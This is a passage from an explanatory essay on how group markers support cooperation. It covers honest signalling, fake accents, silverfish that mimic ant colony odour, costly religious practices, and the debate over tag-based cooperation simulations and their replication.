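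The condition does not include T(ẑ), the cost of the honest signal itself. This cost can be large, zero or negative. If it is negative, the signal is worth sending even if nobody responds.

Honest signalling does sometimes put the signaller at a disadvantage. Lachmann and colleagues give the example of chicks begging for food, whose cries may attract predators whether or not the chick is hungry. If hungry and well-fed chicks face the same risk, it can't be raised for the dishonest ones alone, so honest begging will be risky too.

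### How much a fake stands to gain

Suppose again that b = 3 and c = 1, and that an outsider with a fake marker will meet ten members. If nobody detects the fake, the outsider collects 30 and gives nothing back, so the marker deters fakes only if it costs more than 30 to copy. (In the earlier population model a cost of about 1 per encounter was enough, because false beards only had to do worse than helpers. Someone deciding whether to fake a marker compares faking it with going without the help.)

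Now suppose that members have a 20% chance of detecting the faker in each encounter. A detected faker keeps the help from that encounter but gets none afterwards. The chance of reaching the second encounter is 0.8, the third 0.8², and so on, so the expected number of encounters is (1 − 0.8¹⁰)/0.2, or about 4.5. The expected gain falls to about 13.4, and any cost above that deters faking.

When fakes can be detected, a marker that costs everybody the same can also deter them. A genuine member who gives and receives help in all ten encounters gains 2 each time, or 20 in total, not counting the cost of the marker.

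| Chance of detection per encounter | Fake's expected gain | Genuine member's gain | Equal price that deters only fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 20 | none |
| 5% | 24.1 | 20 | none |
| 10% | 19.5 | 20 | 19.5 to 20 |
| 20% | 13.4 | 20 | 13.4 to 20 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 20 | 6.0 to 20 |

Suppose members and fakes must use the same amount of resources to produce a marker. If fakes are never detected, raising that amount would keep out members before fakes, because members also use resources to help others. Once the chance of detection passes a point somewhere just below 10%, raising the amount would keep out fakes first.

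A penalty for fakes that members catch can replace the price altogether. If the penalty equals b divided by the chance of detection, here 3/0.2 = 15, a fake's expected gain is zero however many encounters it plans. Members then pay nothing, as in Lachmann and colleagues' example. But the penalty needed rises as detection gets rarer, to 30 at a 10% chance and 300 at 1%.

### What makes a marker hard to fake

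A peacock's tail has to be difficult to grow because a female can't check a male's genetic quality before choosing. But selection favours males that can grow the same tail more easily, and Lachmann and colleagues note that a series of such improvements could eventually make the signal unreliable.

A physical constraint is a safer guard against faking. A small animal, for example, may be unable to make a deep call however hard it tries. Biologists call this kind of sign an index. Indices mostly indicate physical traits such as size or strength. The sticky proteins discussed earlier come closest to an index of helping, and they work between cells.

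Punishment can protect markers that are easy to make. Male sparrows have a black patch on the throat, and those with "dominant" patches are more likely to win fights. The patch is easy to grow, but other sparrows attack birds whose patch exaggerates their strength. Lachmann and colleagues, who describe the example as somewhat contentious, think this works because a rival can always test a bird's strength by starting a fight. Cheats also can't evolve a way to reduce the punishment, since other birds impose it. However, misread patches lead to harmful fights even when every bird is honest, and the system works only if fighting is worth the risk to the punishers.

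Secret knowledge, such as a password or Robson's handshake, takes almost no effort to use but protects a group only until an outsider learns it. An eavesdropper can learn a spoken password, but someone with a cryptographic key can prove they have it without revealing it. The word "shibboleth", which has come to mean a password, was a test of accent in the Book of Judges. The Gileadites told each fugitive to say it and killed the Ephraimites, who pronounced it "sibboleth". An accent is difficult to fake because it takes practice to learn.

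In *Shibboleth*, Goodman, Caines and Foley (2023) simulated this situation with ten possible pronunciations on a scale. Mimics could produce sounds near their own, and listeners accepted sounds near theirs. The quality of mimicry and detection was a better predictor of which pronunciation took over than the penalty for getting caught. This is only weak evidence that penalties matter little, because in the simplest of the five versions a caught mimic and a fooled listener suffered the same basic penalty, so raising it hurt both sides.

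Experiments with real accents suggest that people are fairly poor at detecting fakes. For *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents*, Goodman, Crema and colleagues (2024) recorded speakers of seven British and Irish accents, asked them to imitate one another's accents and picked the most convincing attempts. Listeners heard clips of about two seconds and judged whether each speaker was genuine. They were right in 62% of 12,290 judgements, where guessing would give 50%. In a follow-up with the same title, Goodman and Foley (2025) collected 28,100 responses from around the world. They estimated that people judging their own accent were right 64–71% of the time, and everyone else 50–57%.

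Listeners from Belfast, Dublin and Glasgow accounted for this advantage, while speakers of standard British English were no better at judging their own accent than outsiders were. Goodman and Foley suggest that accents matter more locally in the three cities. This seems plausible, but they sampled only 28 to 42 people from each city.

Accuracy at this level would be hard to use. Suppose members judge both fakes and genuine speakers correctly two times in three, and exclude anyone they judge to be fake. In the example above, a fake's expected gain falls to 4.5, but a genuine member's falls from 20 to 5.9, because the group soon expels most of its own members. A sensible group would wait for more evidence before excluding anyone. Real conversations provide far more than two seconds of speech, although a determined impostor would also practise more than these volunteers did.

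### Stolen colony odour

Ants recognize nestmates by a blend of waxy compounds on their bodies. The silverfish *Malayatelura ponerophila* lives in the nests of a Southeast Asian army ant, steals its food and carries the same blend. In *Acquisition of chemical recognition cues facilitates integration into ant societies* (2011), von Beeren, Schulz and colleagues investigated how the silverfish gets the blend. They coated 60 newly hatched ants with a similar compound containing a heavy form of hydrogen, which they could trace, and left them in a nest with silverfish for three days. The silverfish ended up with as much of the compound as the coated ants (about 45 nanograms per square millimetre) and four times as much as the other workers. Woodlice in the same nest had almost none, so the silverfish had evidently rubbed it off the ants.

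Von Beeren and colleagues then kept other silverfish away from ants for six or nine days. These silverfish lost about three quarters of the ant compounds on their bodies. When the silverfish returned, ants seized 26% of the six-day group and 20% of the nine-day group, compared with 4% of silverfish that had never left. Silverfish that spent a day with young ants after their isolation regained the odour and met less aggression, so isolation alone doesn't explain the higher rates. Worker ants that had spent nine days away from the colony met hardly any aggression.

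The forgery works, but it needs constant upkeep. A silverfish that loses the odour has to approach the ants without it to get it back. Even so, the risk at each meeting is small. Each silverfish met up to 50 ants, and the ants seized even the isolated silverfish in fewer than 1% of meetings, though they chased and snapped at them more often than the others.

A silverfish probably does better to take the compounds directly from the ants than to make them itself, because the colony's blend changes with its diet, nest material and the season, and a copy taken from the ants is always up to date. Odour may not be enough for every intruder, however. *Chemical and behavioural strategies along the spectrum of host specificity* (2022) reports tests of other silverfish in which ants eventually detected all of them, including the best match, which scored 0.77 on a scale where 1 is identical.

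### Why a genuine member may still refuse to help

Someone who grew up in Glasgow acquires the accent without effort. In the worked example, this person gains 20 by helping other members and 30 by taking their help and giving none. Even if the group could detect every fake accent, this person would still gain 10 more by not helping. A marker that is hard to fake can show that its carrier belongs to the group, but it is not enough to show that the carrier will help.

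For some purposes it is enough to know that someone belongs to a group. Brusse, Handfield and Zollman (2022), in *Explaining costly religious practices*, point out that people who share a religion often share expectations about marriage and bringing up children. Religious practice can help them find each other, and because this is a coordination game, nobody gains by pretending. They also discuss gang tattoos, which do a loyal member little harm but could get a defector killed. Such a tattoo is good evidence that someone intends to stay in the gang, but much weaker evidence that they will share what they have.

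An entry cost can screen for helpfulness if helpers expect to gain more from membership than cheats do. The table above also applies if members detect refusals to help. If they always notice a refusal and expel the person at once, a cheat gains 3 and a helper 20, so any entry cost between 3 and 20 attracts only helpers. Lang, Chvaja and colleagues (2022), in *Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action*, attribute to Roberts the general argument that a cheat shouldn't be able to recover the cost in a single interaction. They contrast it with the anthropologist Richard Sosis's proposal that committed members feel the cost less, so the cost could deter cheats even from a single encounter.

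Lang and colleagues tested whether a cost separates cooperative people from selfish ones. They first used a game to classify 372 Czech students as cooperative, selfish or in between. The students then chose between two kinds of group for five rounds of another game. In each round, four players received 40 crowns each and could put money into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and shared equally among them. One kind of group was free to join, while in the other, members first had to throw away part of their 40 crowns as a sign that they meant to contribute.

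When the sacrifice was 6 crowns a round, 57% of cooperative students and 32% of selfish ones chose the group that required it. When it was 1 crown, 67% and 61% did, though the difference between the 6-crown and 1-crown results was uncertain. Members of the 6-crown group had an estimated 6% chance of contributing nothing, compared with 25% in the free group. But they earned no more than the free group, because the sacrifice cancelled out their gains, and the 1-crown group earned the most.

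Giving up 6 crowns should not have deterred a calculating free-rider. A free-rider would make 85 crowns a round in the costly group if the three other members each contributed their remaining 34, but only 70 in a free group if the others contributed half of their 40. Contributions were anonymous, so nobody could identify the free-rider. The selfish students who stayed away may have doubted that the others would contribute more, or just disliked the waste, which 30% of them mentioned, compared with 14% of cooperative students. This fits Sosis's idea better than a strict separating equilibrium, but Lang and colleagues suspect that cooperative students expected larger benefits. *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius* (2025) is consistent with this. Committed participants rated the costs as high but saw greater benefits, especially supernatural ones.

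Lang and colleagues cite a field study of religious kibbutzim in Israel, where members who reported taking part in more public ritual also contributed more in a similar game. In two South Indian villages, regular worshippers were more likely to give help and to be asked for it. People attend rituals for many reasons, so these studies can't show that the burden of ritual is what separates cooperative people from others. Research on how long communes survive bears on the same theory, but it can't show this either. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, compared the demands that 83 nineteenth-century American communes made on their members, and researchers often cite it as evidence that demanding groups last longer. Bader, Mencken and Parker, in *Where Have All the Communes Gone*, found no significant direct effect of religion on the survival of 454 modern communes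 once they allowed for size, age and ownership of land. They tested religion rather than strictness, so both results may be right.

Groups can also demand sacrifices that fall mainly on cheats. Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, argued that perfectly rational people could benefit from joining a religion with strange prohibitions, because these reduce free-riding. A rule that makes life outside the group less rewarding matters little to someone who spends all their time inside it. An experiment described by Oxford University Press (2013) tested this idea by letting players choose between groups that differed in how much they could keep of any money they held back. In the strictest groups a dollar held back paid only 55 cents, so members who contributed everything lost nothing by the rule. Free-riders tended to avoid these groups, and those who joined had more reason to contribute.

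## The view that cooperation survives because markers keep changing

The views described so far all depend on a marker staying reliable, but several computer simulations suggest that cooperation can survive without one that does. Even if cheats eventually ruin every group that forms around a marker, most of the population can still be cooperating at any given time if new groups form faster than cheats ruin the old ones. *Cooperation through the Endogenous Evolution of Social Structure* (Hales and Shutters, 2013) treats this faster formation of groups as a necessary condition, along with freedom to move between groups.

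### Hales's tag groups

The computer scientist David Hales published one of the simplest simulations of this kind in 2000. Each agent had a tag, which was a string of binary digits, and a strategy, which was either to cooperate or to defect. Each generation had three steps:

1. Agents played a one-off prisoner's dilemma with a random partner that had exactly the same tag. An agent whose tag nobody shared played with a random member of the population.
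2. Agents reproduced in proportion to their average payoff, and their offspring inherited both the tag and the strategy.
3. Mutation gave some offspring a new tag and switched the strategy of others.

The tag affected only who played with whom. A cooperator cooperated with every partner, including a defector that shared its tag.

Suppose again that b = 3 and c = 1, and that a fraction x of a large tag group cooperates. Cooperators then average 3x − 1, defectors average 3x, and the whole group averages 2x. Defectors therefore spread through the group, as false beards do. But everyone in a group without defectors gets 2, so a group with defectors starts to shrink relative to groups without them. Once fewer than two thirds of its members cooperate, even its defectors get less than 2.

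Szabó and Fáth describe the typical life cycle of a tag group in *Evolutionary games on graphs*. A cooperator acquires a new tag by mutation, and its descendants cooperate with one another and multiply. Eventually a mutation produces a defector among them. Its descendants take over the group, which soon dies out, and growing cooperative groups fill the space. A defector that acquires a new tag can't start a lasting group. It may do well while it is alone and playing with strangers, but once several of its offspring share the tag, they can exploit only one another.

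Hales and Shutters plot 200 generations of a typical run, in which cooperative groups appear, last for a while and disappear soon after defectors get in. The highest-scoring agents at any moment are defectors, but defectors are rare in the population because the groups they live in don't last.

### The race between new groups and cheats

If one offspring in 100 gets a new tag and one in 1,000 switches strategy, a cooperative group of 100 agents will, on average, have one agent leave to start a new group each generation and produce a defector once every ten generations. About ten agents will have left before the first defector appears, and more will leave while its descendants spread. If more than one of the agents that left founds a lasting group, cooperative groups multiply until they fill the population. If the two mutation rates were swapped, about ten defectors would appear for every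 agent that left, and the groups would die out faster than they could multiply.

Hales writes in *From Selfish Nodes to Cooperative Networks* that the earlier tag models needed tags to mutate about ten times as fast as behaviour. Later mathematical models put more weight on the number of possible tags, and Hales's simulation also needed many of them. One likely reason is that with few tags, a defector whose tag mutates will often land in an existing cooperative group.

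This kind of cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, because a player could gain by changing only their own choice. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) makes the point for two players in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is still the better choice whatever tags they see. Cooperation lasts in an evolving population only because the mix of tags and strategies keeps changing.

It also matters that the agents don't plan ahead. Hales and Shutters interpret reproduction as imitation, so members of a failing group tend to leave it by copying someone more successful elsewhere. But an agent that understood the situation could find a cooperative group, copy its tag and defect. Such cheats would appear much faster than mutation produces them, and new groups might not form fast enough to keep up. The argument is therefore stronger for genes and simple imitation than for people who can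 work out where they would gain most by cheating.

### Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod's simulation

The best-known version of this view comes from the simulation by Riolo and colleagues. Their agents met at random rather than looking for partners with the same tag, and the tag determined whether one helped the other.

The population consisted of 100 agents. Each started with two random numbers, a tag between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of at least 0. In each generation, every agent had a chance to donate to three others chosen at random. It donated to those whose tags differed from its own by no more than its tolerance. An agent with a tag of 0.50 and a tolerance of 0.02 would help one with a tag of 0.515. If the second agent had a tolerance of only 0.005, it would not help the first in return.

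Each donation took 0.1 from the donor's score and added 1 to the recipient's, as in the earlier examples. After all the meetings, the program compared each agent's score with that of another agent chosen at random, and the higher scorer left an offspring with the same tag and tolerance. On average, the best agent left two offspring, the median agent one and the worst none. Each offspring had a one in ten chance of getting a completely new tag. It also had a one in ten chance of a small change in tolerance, typically about 0.01 up or down, and the program reset any tolerance below 0 to 0.

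Riolo and colleagues ran the simulation 30 times for 30,000 generations. On average, agents donated in 73.6% of meetings. They then varied the number of chances to donate per generation and the cost of donating:

| Chances to donate (cost 0.1) | Donation rate | Cost of donating (three chances) | Donation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.05 | 73.7% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 0.1 | 73.6% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 0.2 | 73.6% |
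| 4 | 76.8% | 0.3 | 73.5% |
| 6 | 78.7% | 0.4 | 60.1% |
| 8 | 79.2% | 0.5 | 24.7% |
| 10 | 79.2% | 0.6 | 2.2% |

Donation rates were high because most agents had nearly the same tag, not because agents were willing to help just anyone. The average tolerance in the standard runs was 0.019, so if tags had been spread evenly between 0 and 1, agents would have donated in a little under 4% of meetings.

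The rates at the bottom of the left half are also close to the highest the rules allow. One offspring in ten gets a random new tag, so at most about 90% of agents can belong to a single cluster of similar tags. Two agents that meet will then both belong to it about 81% of the time.

### Why cooperation collapses so suddenly

The sharp changes in the table probably result more from how agents reproduced than from tags. The program checked only which of two agents had scored higher, not by how much. Suppose one agent donates to another and all the rest score 0. The recipient, with 1, wins any comparison, and the donor, with −0.1, loses any comparison. The donation therefore hurts the donor's reproduction as much as it helps the recipient's, although the recipient gains ten times what the donor loses. With more meetings, donors are more likely to receive a donation themselves, which raises their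 scores above 0.

Riolo and colleagues also tried a rule under which an agent copied a better one with a probability proportional to the difference in their scores. This raised the donation rate with one chance to donate per generation from 2% to 49%. The jump between two and three chances is therefore not a general threshold for tag-based cooperation.

The same reasoning helps explain the effect of cost. An agent that donates three times and receives one donation scores 1 − 3c. At a cost of 0.3 its score is 0.1, which is still better than the zero scored by an agent that neither gives nor receives. At a cost of 0.4 its score is −0.2, so it does worse than the inactive agent. The donation rate begins to fall somewhere between these two costs. At a cost of 0.6, even an agent that gives twice and receives once scores below zero.

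### The cycle of tolerance

The donation rate rises and falls in a repeating cycle, which its average does not show. At the start of a run, average tolerance is about 0.5 and agents donate in about 67% of meetings. Less tolerant agents do better because they receive help from the others but give less. In the run that Riolo and colleagues describe in detail, average tolerance had fallen to 0.020 by generation 70, and the donation rate to 43%.

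By then, a few small groups of agents happened to have both similar tags and low tolerances. Their members helped one another and multiplied, until one group, the dominant cluster, included 75–80% of the population. Whether every agent started with a high or a low tolerance made little difference after the first few generations.

Once a cluster is dominant, few agents have tags slightly different from those of its members, so a member gains very little by being strict about whom it helps. Mutation then tends to raise tolerance, because tolerance starts close to zero and can't go below it. The average tolerance in a dominant cluster rose from 0.010 when the cluster formed to 0.027 by the time another replaced it.

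This rise makes the cluster easy to exploit. Suppose its members have a tag of 0.500 and a tolerance of 0.027, and a mutant appears with a tag of 0.515 and a tolerance of 0.005. The members all donate to the mutant, but it doesn't donate to them. If nearly everyone belongs to the cluster, the mutant averages a payoff of 3 per generation and the members average 2.7.

The mutant's offspring inherit its tag, so they donate to one another but still not to the old cluster. When they make up half the population, they average 2.85 and the old members average 1.2, because the old members receive help only from each other. The donation rate is then 75% if all the old members still help agents with the new tag, and 50% if none do. It recovers as the old cluster dies out. In the run described above, new clusters took over at generations 226 and 356.

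The mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak called these slow rises and sudden falls "tides of tolerance". *A Minimal Model for Tag-based Cooperation* reproduces them in a simpler simulation, provided there is a net drift towards more cooperation. The swings are smaller than the name suggests. With a tolerance of 0.027, an agent still refuses to help agents with about 95% of the possible tags.

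The mutant that brings down a cluster carries a new tag, and its descendants become the next cooperators, whereas a takeover by false beards or Robson's cheats leaves only defectors. Agents with identical tags always donate, since a difference of zero is within any tolerance, so the mutant's descendants must cooperate with each other. Because of this rule, Roberts and Sherratt complained that the simulation excluded false beards.

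### Cooperation without memory or reputation

Riolo and colleagues concluded that cooperation can arise and last even if agents have no memory of past encounters, rarely meet the same partner twice and hear nothing about how others have behaved. They based their model on an earlier one by Nowak and Sigmund, in which donors needed to know whether a recipient had been generous to others. In the new model, donating had no effect on an agent's chance of receiving help later, so the simulation produced cooperation without reciprocity.

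Cooperation in the tag simulation by Riolo and colleagues still depended on kinship. The members of a dominant cluster are mostly descendants of one founder. When a cluster first became dominant, 79% of its members on average had exactly the same tag, and ten generations later 97% did. Riolo and colleagues call this figure relatedness, although it is not the r in Hamilton's rule, and they accept that common descent strongly influences whether cooperation lasts. In effect, the tag lets relatives recognize each other in a population that mixes at random. If agents learn from each other instead of reproducing, the members of a cluster are those that have copied the same agent, directly or through others.

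The result is still surprising because cooperation almost disappeared in the four-scent simulation described earlier when agents interacted at random. That simulation had only four possible markers, whereas Riolo and colleagues allowed any number between 0 and 1. Agents in the four-scent simulation could also refuse to help others with the same marker.

One offspring in ten had a new tag, compared with the one in 100,000 that Hamilton used for mutations in a gene. Fashions in clothing might change as fast as the tags did, but a protein on the surface of a cell is unlikely to change anywhere near that fast.

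## Was cooperation built into the first tag simulations?

In the simulation by Riolo and colleagues, agents with identical tags had to donate to each other because tolerance could not fall below zero. Nearly all members of an established cluster had the same tag, so cooperation within the cluster was almost entirely forced.

### Roberts and Sherratt's change

Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, re-created the simulation with one change. They let tolerance fall below zero, to −0.000001, and an agent with a negative tolerance donated to nobody. They kept the limit this close to zero so that any upward mutation would turn such an agent back into a donor. In 30 runs of 30,000 generations, agents donated in an average of 1.48% of meetings, compared with 73.6% in the original simulation.

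Agents with the same tag now faced an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Mutants that kept the tag but stopped donating could take over a cluster, as false beards do. Roberts and Sherratt concluded that Riolo and colleagues had built cooperation between similar agents into the rules and so could not present it as a finding.

*A Minimal Model for Tag-based Cooperation* makes a similar point with algebra. If agents that never donate replace the intolerant agents in its model, tags no longer affect anyone's payoff and only a prisoner's dilemma remains. This support is weaker than it sounds because the model has only two levels of tolerance and the tolerant agents donate to everybody, so no agent uses tags after the replacement.

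### The reply

Riolo and colleagues reproduced the collapse but interpreted it differently. They built a more general simulation, with their own rules at one extreme and Roberts and Sherratt's at the other. Cooperation could emerge when mutation was less strongly biased towards never donating. The amount of cooperation depended on the number of meetings, the cost of donating and how agents reproduced or learned.

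Roberts and Sherratt's version did produce refusers very quickly. At the original mutation rates, about 1.6% of the offspring of a donor with a tolerance of 0.01 would be refusers, and 5% if its tolerance was zero. New tags appeared only two to six times as often as refusers, while Hales's earlier models needed a factor of ten. But "biased" seems the wrong word, because a tolerance mutation turned a refuser's offspring into a donor half the time, and a donor's offspring into a refuser at most half the time.

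Riolo and colleagues also tried a separate inherited trait that switched donation off completely. They wrote that cooperation still emerged under some conditions, but they gave no donation rates.

They also argued more generally that critics had confused the stability of one tag group with the average across the population, which can stay high if new groups replace those that collapse. Hales's simulation shows that this argument is sound, but the result still fails under Roberts and Sherratt's rules. The 1.48% is already an average over the whole population and 30,000 generations, so any new groups formed too slowly to keep the average high.

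Riolo and colleagues argued that cooperation was not built in, because agents in their original simulation rarely donated when they had few meetings or when donors had to give up a lot. Their argument has some merit, since requiring identical agents to donate to each other achieves little unless identical agents become common, and no rule guaranteed that they would. However, some of the low donation rates they cited turned out to depend on a rule they had not published.

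### What happens when two agents tie

Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, compared the published results with two independent re-implementations of the simulation. The re-implementations agreed closely with each other, but they matched the original only when agents had three or more chances to donate per generation at a low cost. With two chances, for example, the re-implementations gave a donation rate of 42.6%, while the published figure was 4.3%.

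The cause was that the published description left out what happened when two agents had the same score. Edmonds and Hales tried three rules: tossing a coin, letting the agent keep its own traits, and making it copy the other agent. The second rule reproduced the published figures almost exactly.

| Chances to donate | Cost | Published | Coin toss | Keep own traits | Copy the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
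| 1 | 0.1 | 2.1% | 5.1% | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 4.3% | 42.6% | 4.4% | 49.6% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 73.6% | 73.7% | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 24.7% | 45.9% | 26.2% | 46.7% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.2% | 8.1% | 2.1% | 9.9% |

Ties are common because every agent that neither gives nor receives scores zero. A simulation can let tied agents keep their traits or break ties at random. If ties are broken at random, some agents are copied along with their tags, and a few such copies are enough to start a cluster.

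### Cooperation only between exact copies

Edmonds and Hales then changed the donation rule so that an agent donated only if the difference between two tags was less than its tolerance, rather than less than or equal to it. Donation fell to 0.0% for every number of meetings and every cost they tried. An agent with a tolerance of zero could now refuse even an exact copy of itself, so this change was nearly the same as Roberts and Sherratt's.

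In another test they kept the original donation rule but added a very small random error each time an offspring inherited a tag. With three chances to donate and ties settled by coin toss, the donation rate fell from 73.7% to 4.0%. With ten chances it fell from 79.4% to 12.1%. The errors mattered because parents and offspring no longer had identical tags, so intolerant agents could refuse their own relatives. Such small errors should have made little difference if agents had been cooperating with others that were merely similar.

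The third test removed tolerance, so agents donated only to exact matches. When a coin toss settled ties, the donation rate was 75.3%, slightly higher than before. Copying produces, by chance, a few agents with the same tag. These must all donate to one another, so none of them can cheat, and a mutant with a slightly different tag gets nothing from the group. The group therefore grows until little except the steady supply of new tags limits its growth.

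The same test gave 0% under the original tie rule. When all the tags are different, every agent scores zero, so every comparison is a tie. Each agent then keeps its own tag, and no copies appear.

Tolerance therefore had very little effect. Edmonds and Hales also counted donations between agents with different tags and found almost none. The original conclusion was that donating to sufficiently similar agents can establish cooperation. Edmonds and Hales replaced it with the narrower claim that cooperation can arise without reciprocity if agents must donate to others with identical tags and groups can copy their tags exactly. In genetic terms, this is a green beard that mutation cannot separate from the helping behavior.

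### Simulations that allow cheating

Spector and Klein (2006), in *Genetic Stability and Territorial Structure Facilitate the Evolution of Tag-Mediated Altruism*, still let agents refuse others with the same tag, but arranged them in a ring where each could interact and compete only with agents nearby. When they limited each agent to its two immediate neighbors, the donation rate rose to 55.8%. It reached about 84% when they also reduced the mutation rate from 10% to 1%.

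Spector and Klein describe this as a form of kin selection, helped by genetic drift (random changes in how common a gene is). They found substantial donation even when the donor lost as much as the recipient gained, a case where Hamilton's rule predicts no advantage even between clones. However, the rule concerns effects on reproduction, which are not proportional to payoffs in simulations of this type.

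*Tag-Mediated Altruism is Contingent on How Cheaters Are Defined* (Shutters and Hales, 2013) compared four kinds of cheating in the same program. In the mildest, agents had to donate to others with identical tags, as in the original. In the next, tolerance could fall below zero. The other two added a switch that turned donation off, and later mutations could reverse it in only one of these versions. The table shows donation rates over the last 1,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs.

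| Who meets whom | Mutation rate | Must donate to identical tags | Tolerance can fall below zero | Reversible switch | Irreversible switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 1 in 10 | 73.8% | 3.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Anyone | 1 in 100 | 97.7% | 8.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Ten nearest on each side | 1 in 100 | 97.3% | 16.9% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| Nearest on each side | 1 in 100 | 91.8% | 86.6% | 15.7% | 0.0% |

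The first row uses the original settings. The 3.8% is higher than Roberts and Sherratt's 1.48%, perhaps because Shutters and Hales settled ties by coin toss. Shutters and Hales found the 1.6% in that row puzzling, since Riolo and colleagues had reported that cooperation emerged with a switch of this kind.

The zeros in the last column are less informative, because if a switch can never be turned back on, mutation alone will eventually turn it off in everyone. But refusers usually took over within 10 to 20 generations. At a mutation rate of one in 100, mutation alone would have converted less than a fifth of the population in that time, so selection must have caused most of the spread.

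Living next to relatives protected cooperation well against negative tolerance but poorly against the switch, probably because the two kinds of cheat arise at different rates. Once tolerance has drifted up to 0.05, for example, a typical mutation of 0.01 will almost never take it below zero, but the switch still flips in one offspring in 100, regardless of the parent's tolerance.

Shutters and Hales also gave the switch and the tags the same mutation rate, so although their results are strong evidence against the original simulation, they didn't test the claim that cooperation survives when tags change much faster than behaviour. Hales's simulation from 2000 supports that claim, and Roberts and Sherratt's objection doesn't apply to it, because its agents could defect against others with the same tag.

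Two further simulations allowed cheating in richer settings, with more modest results. *Tags and the Evolution of Cooperation in Complex Environments* (Spector, Klein and Perry, 2004) simulated flying agents that competed for food and could share it. Small evolving programs controlled the agents, which could survive well without sharing. On average, 21.0% of agents shared at least once in their lives when they could recognize similar tags, compared with 12.1% when they could not tell others apart and 27.3% when they could compare whole programs. Sharing once in a lifetime is a much lower standard than donating in three quarters of meetings, but tags evidently helped. They may have served as a rough guide to genetic similarity, which Spector and colleagues suggested but did not test.

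In *The Emergence of Symbiotic Groups Resulting from Skill-Differentiation and Tags*, Edmonds (2006) used the stricter "less than" rule, so agents could refuse even exact copies. Each agent could gather only one kind of food but needed several, and it gave away only its surplus. In one run with three kinds of food, agents donated on about 60% of occasions for some 200 rounds. Agents that took food without giving any then multiplied until the group collapsed, and a new group began to form about 150 rounds later. The population would have died out if Edmonds had not added two random newcomers each round. Groups rose and fell as Riolo and colleagues had described, even though donation was not compulsory. However, this is not a pure donation game, because agents that only take food starve once they have driven out the agents that gather the other foods.

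Together, these simulations largely undermine the original claim that similarity is enough to sustain cooperation among agents that meet at random. When agents are free to cheat, cooperation can still survive if neighbours are relatives, agents need what others produce, or new tags appear much faster than new cheats.

### Checks for a tag simulation

Tag simulations should let agents refuse others with the same tag, and should vary how often mutation produces such refusers. The switch that Shutters and Hales used is a better test than negative tolerance, because agents can't escape it by becoming more tolerant. The switch should be reversible, because otherwise mutation alone will decide the outcome.

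Simulations should also copy tags with small errors, since accents and scents are never reproduced exactly. Giving agents more chances to donate may not make up for these errors. In Edmonds and Hales's noisy version, the donation rate peaked at about 15% with eight chances, and was lower with ten and lower still with 20 or 40.

A third check is to let agents inherit or learn the tag and the behaviour separately. Riolo and colleagues' agents always copied both together, but a person can copy a stranger's hat without copying the stranger's generosity. This check is useful only if agents can refuse to donate, because otherwise anyone who copies the tag has to donate to everyone else who has it. It should also be run with agents that mix freely, because Hammond and Axelrod (2006) found that, as in the four-scent simulation, a bias towards similar agents became widespread only when offspring stayed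 near their parents.

The last check is to try different rules for ties and reproduction. When Edmonds and Hales made reproduction proportional to score, the results resembled those from the rule that has tied agents copy each other, not the published results. They argue that researchers should independently replicate simulations, just as they would experiments. This can be difficult. Hales tried and failed to reproduce an early version of Edmonds's own food-sharing simulation, although a later re-implementation by Emma Norling gave very similar results.

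## How many markers are needed, and how fast must they change?

When agents can cheat others that share their marker, helpers need markers that no cheats carry yet. Estimates of how many markers this takes and how often they must change differ widely across several mathematical models, mainly because relatives live next to each other in some models and everyone mixes in others.

### What drives the cycles

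Traulsen and Schuster's *A Minimal Model for Tag-based Cooperation* (2003) uses only two markers, red and blue, to isolate what makes one marker replace another. Tolerant agents help everyone, and strict agents help only their own colour. As in the 2001 simulation, no agent can refuse to help its own colour, so the model can't show whether cooperation survives cheats.

If everyone is red, tolerant and strict reds both get b − c, because both types help every red they meet. A strict blue newcomer receives b from every tolerant red and gives nothing back, so if a fraction t of the reds are tolerant, it averages bt. It can invade only if bt is larger than b − c. With b = 1 and c = 0.1, more than 90% of the reds must be tolerant, and with c = 0.4, more than 60%.

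The payoffs don't push tolerance up to that level, so Traulsen and Schuster added a drift that made a small fixed share of strict agents tolerant at each step. Red and blue then alternated as the dominant colour, and while the drift was small, doubling it made them alternate about twice as often. Without the drift, one colour became dominant and stayed so. In the 2001 simulation, the drift came from the floor on tolerance. Traulsen and Schuster found that 50.0% of tolerance mutations there raised tolerance and only 39.8% lowered it.

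If agents can cheat their own colour, no drift is needed, because cheats bring down each colour by themselves.

### Why loose coupling can protect cooperation

Jansen and van Baalen (2006), in *Altruism through beard chromodynamics*, simulated a population in which neighbours tend to be relatives. Each agent had one of many beard colours and was either a helper, which helped neighbours of its own colour, or a cheat, which helped nobody. Jansen and van Baalen varied how tightly colour and behaviour were coupled, meaning how often offspring inherited both together.

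Many colours coexisted and altruism persisted when separate, loosely coupled genes controlled colour and behaviour. When offspring always inherited the two traits together, the population became highly unstable and altruism disappeared, even though tight coupling would seem to keep cheats from acquiring the helpers' colours.

When colour and behaviour are tightly coupled, the descendants of a red helper are all red helpers until a rare mutation produces a red cheat. By then, red may have displaced most of the other colours. The cheat's descendants spread through the reds, and helpers have few other colours left to start again with.

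With loose coupling, cheats acquire the red marker while red is still spreading. This hurts the red helpers, but it also stops red from displacing the other colours. When genes are reshuffled, a red helper and a blue cheat can produce blue helpers as often as red cheats. If blue is rare in the area, a blue helper has few cheats to exploit it, and most of its blue neighbours will be its own offspring. Blue then spreads until blue cheats do too, and by that time helpers have appeared in some other rare colour.

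Helpers therefore do better in rare colours than in common ones, which keeps many colours in the population. The colours also rise and fall at different times and places, so the total amount of helping changes much less than the amount within any one colour.

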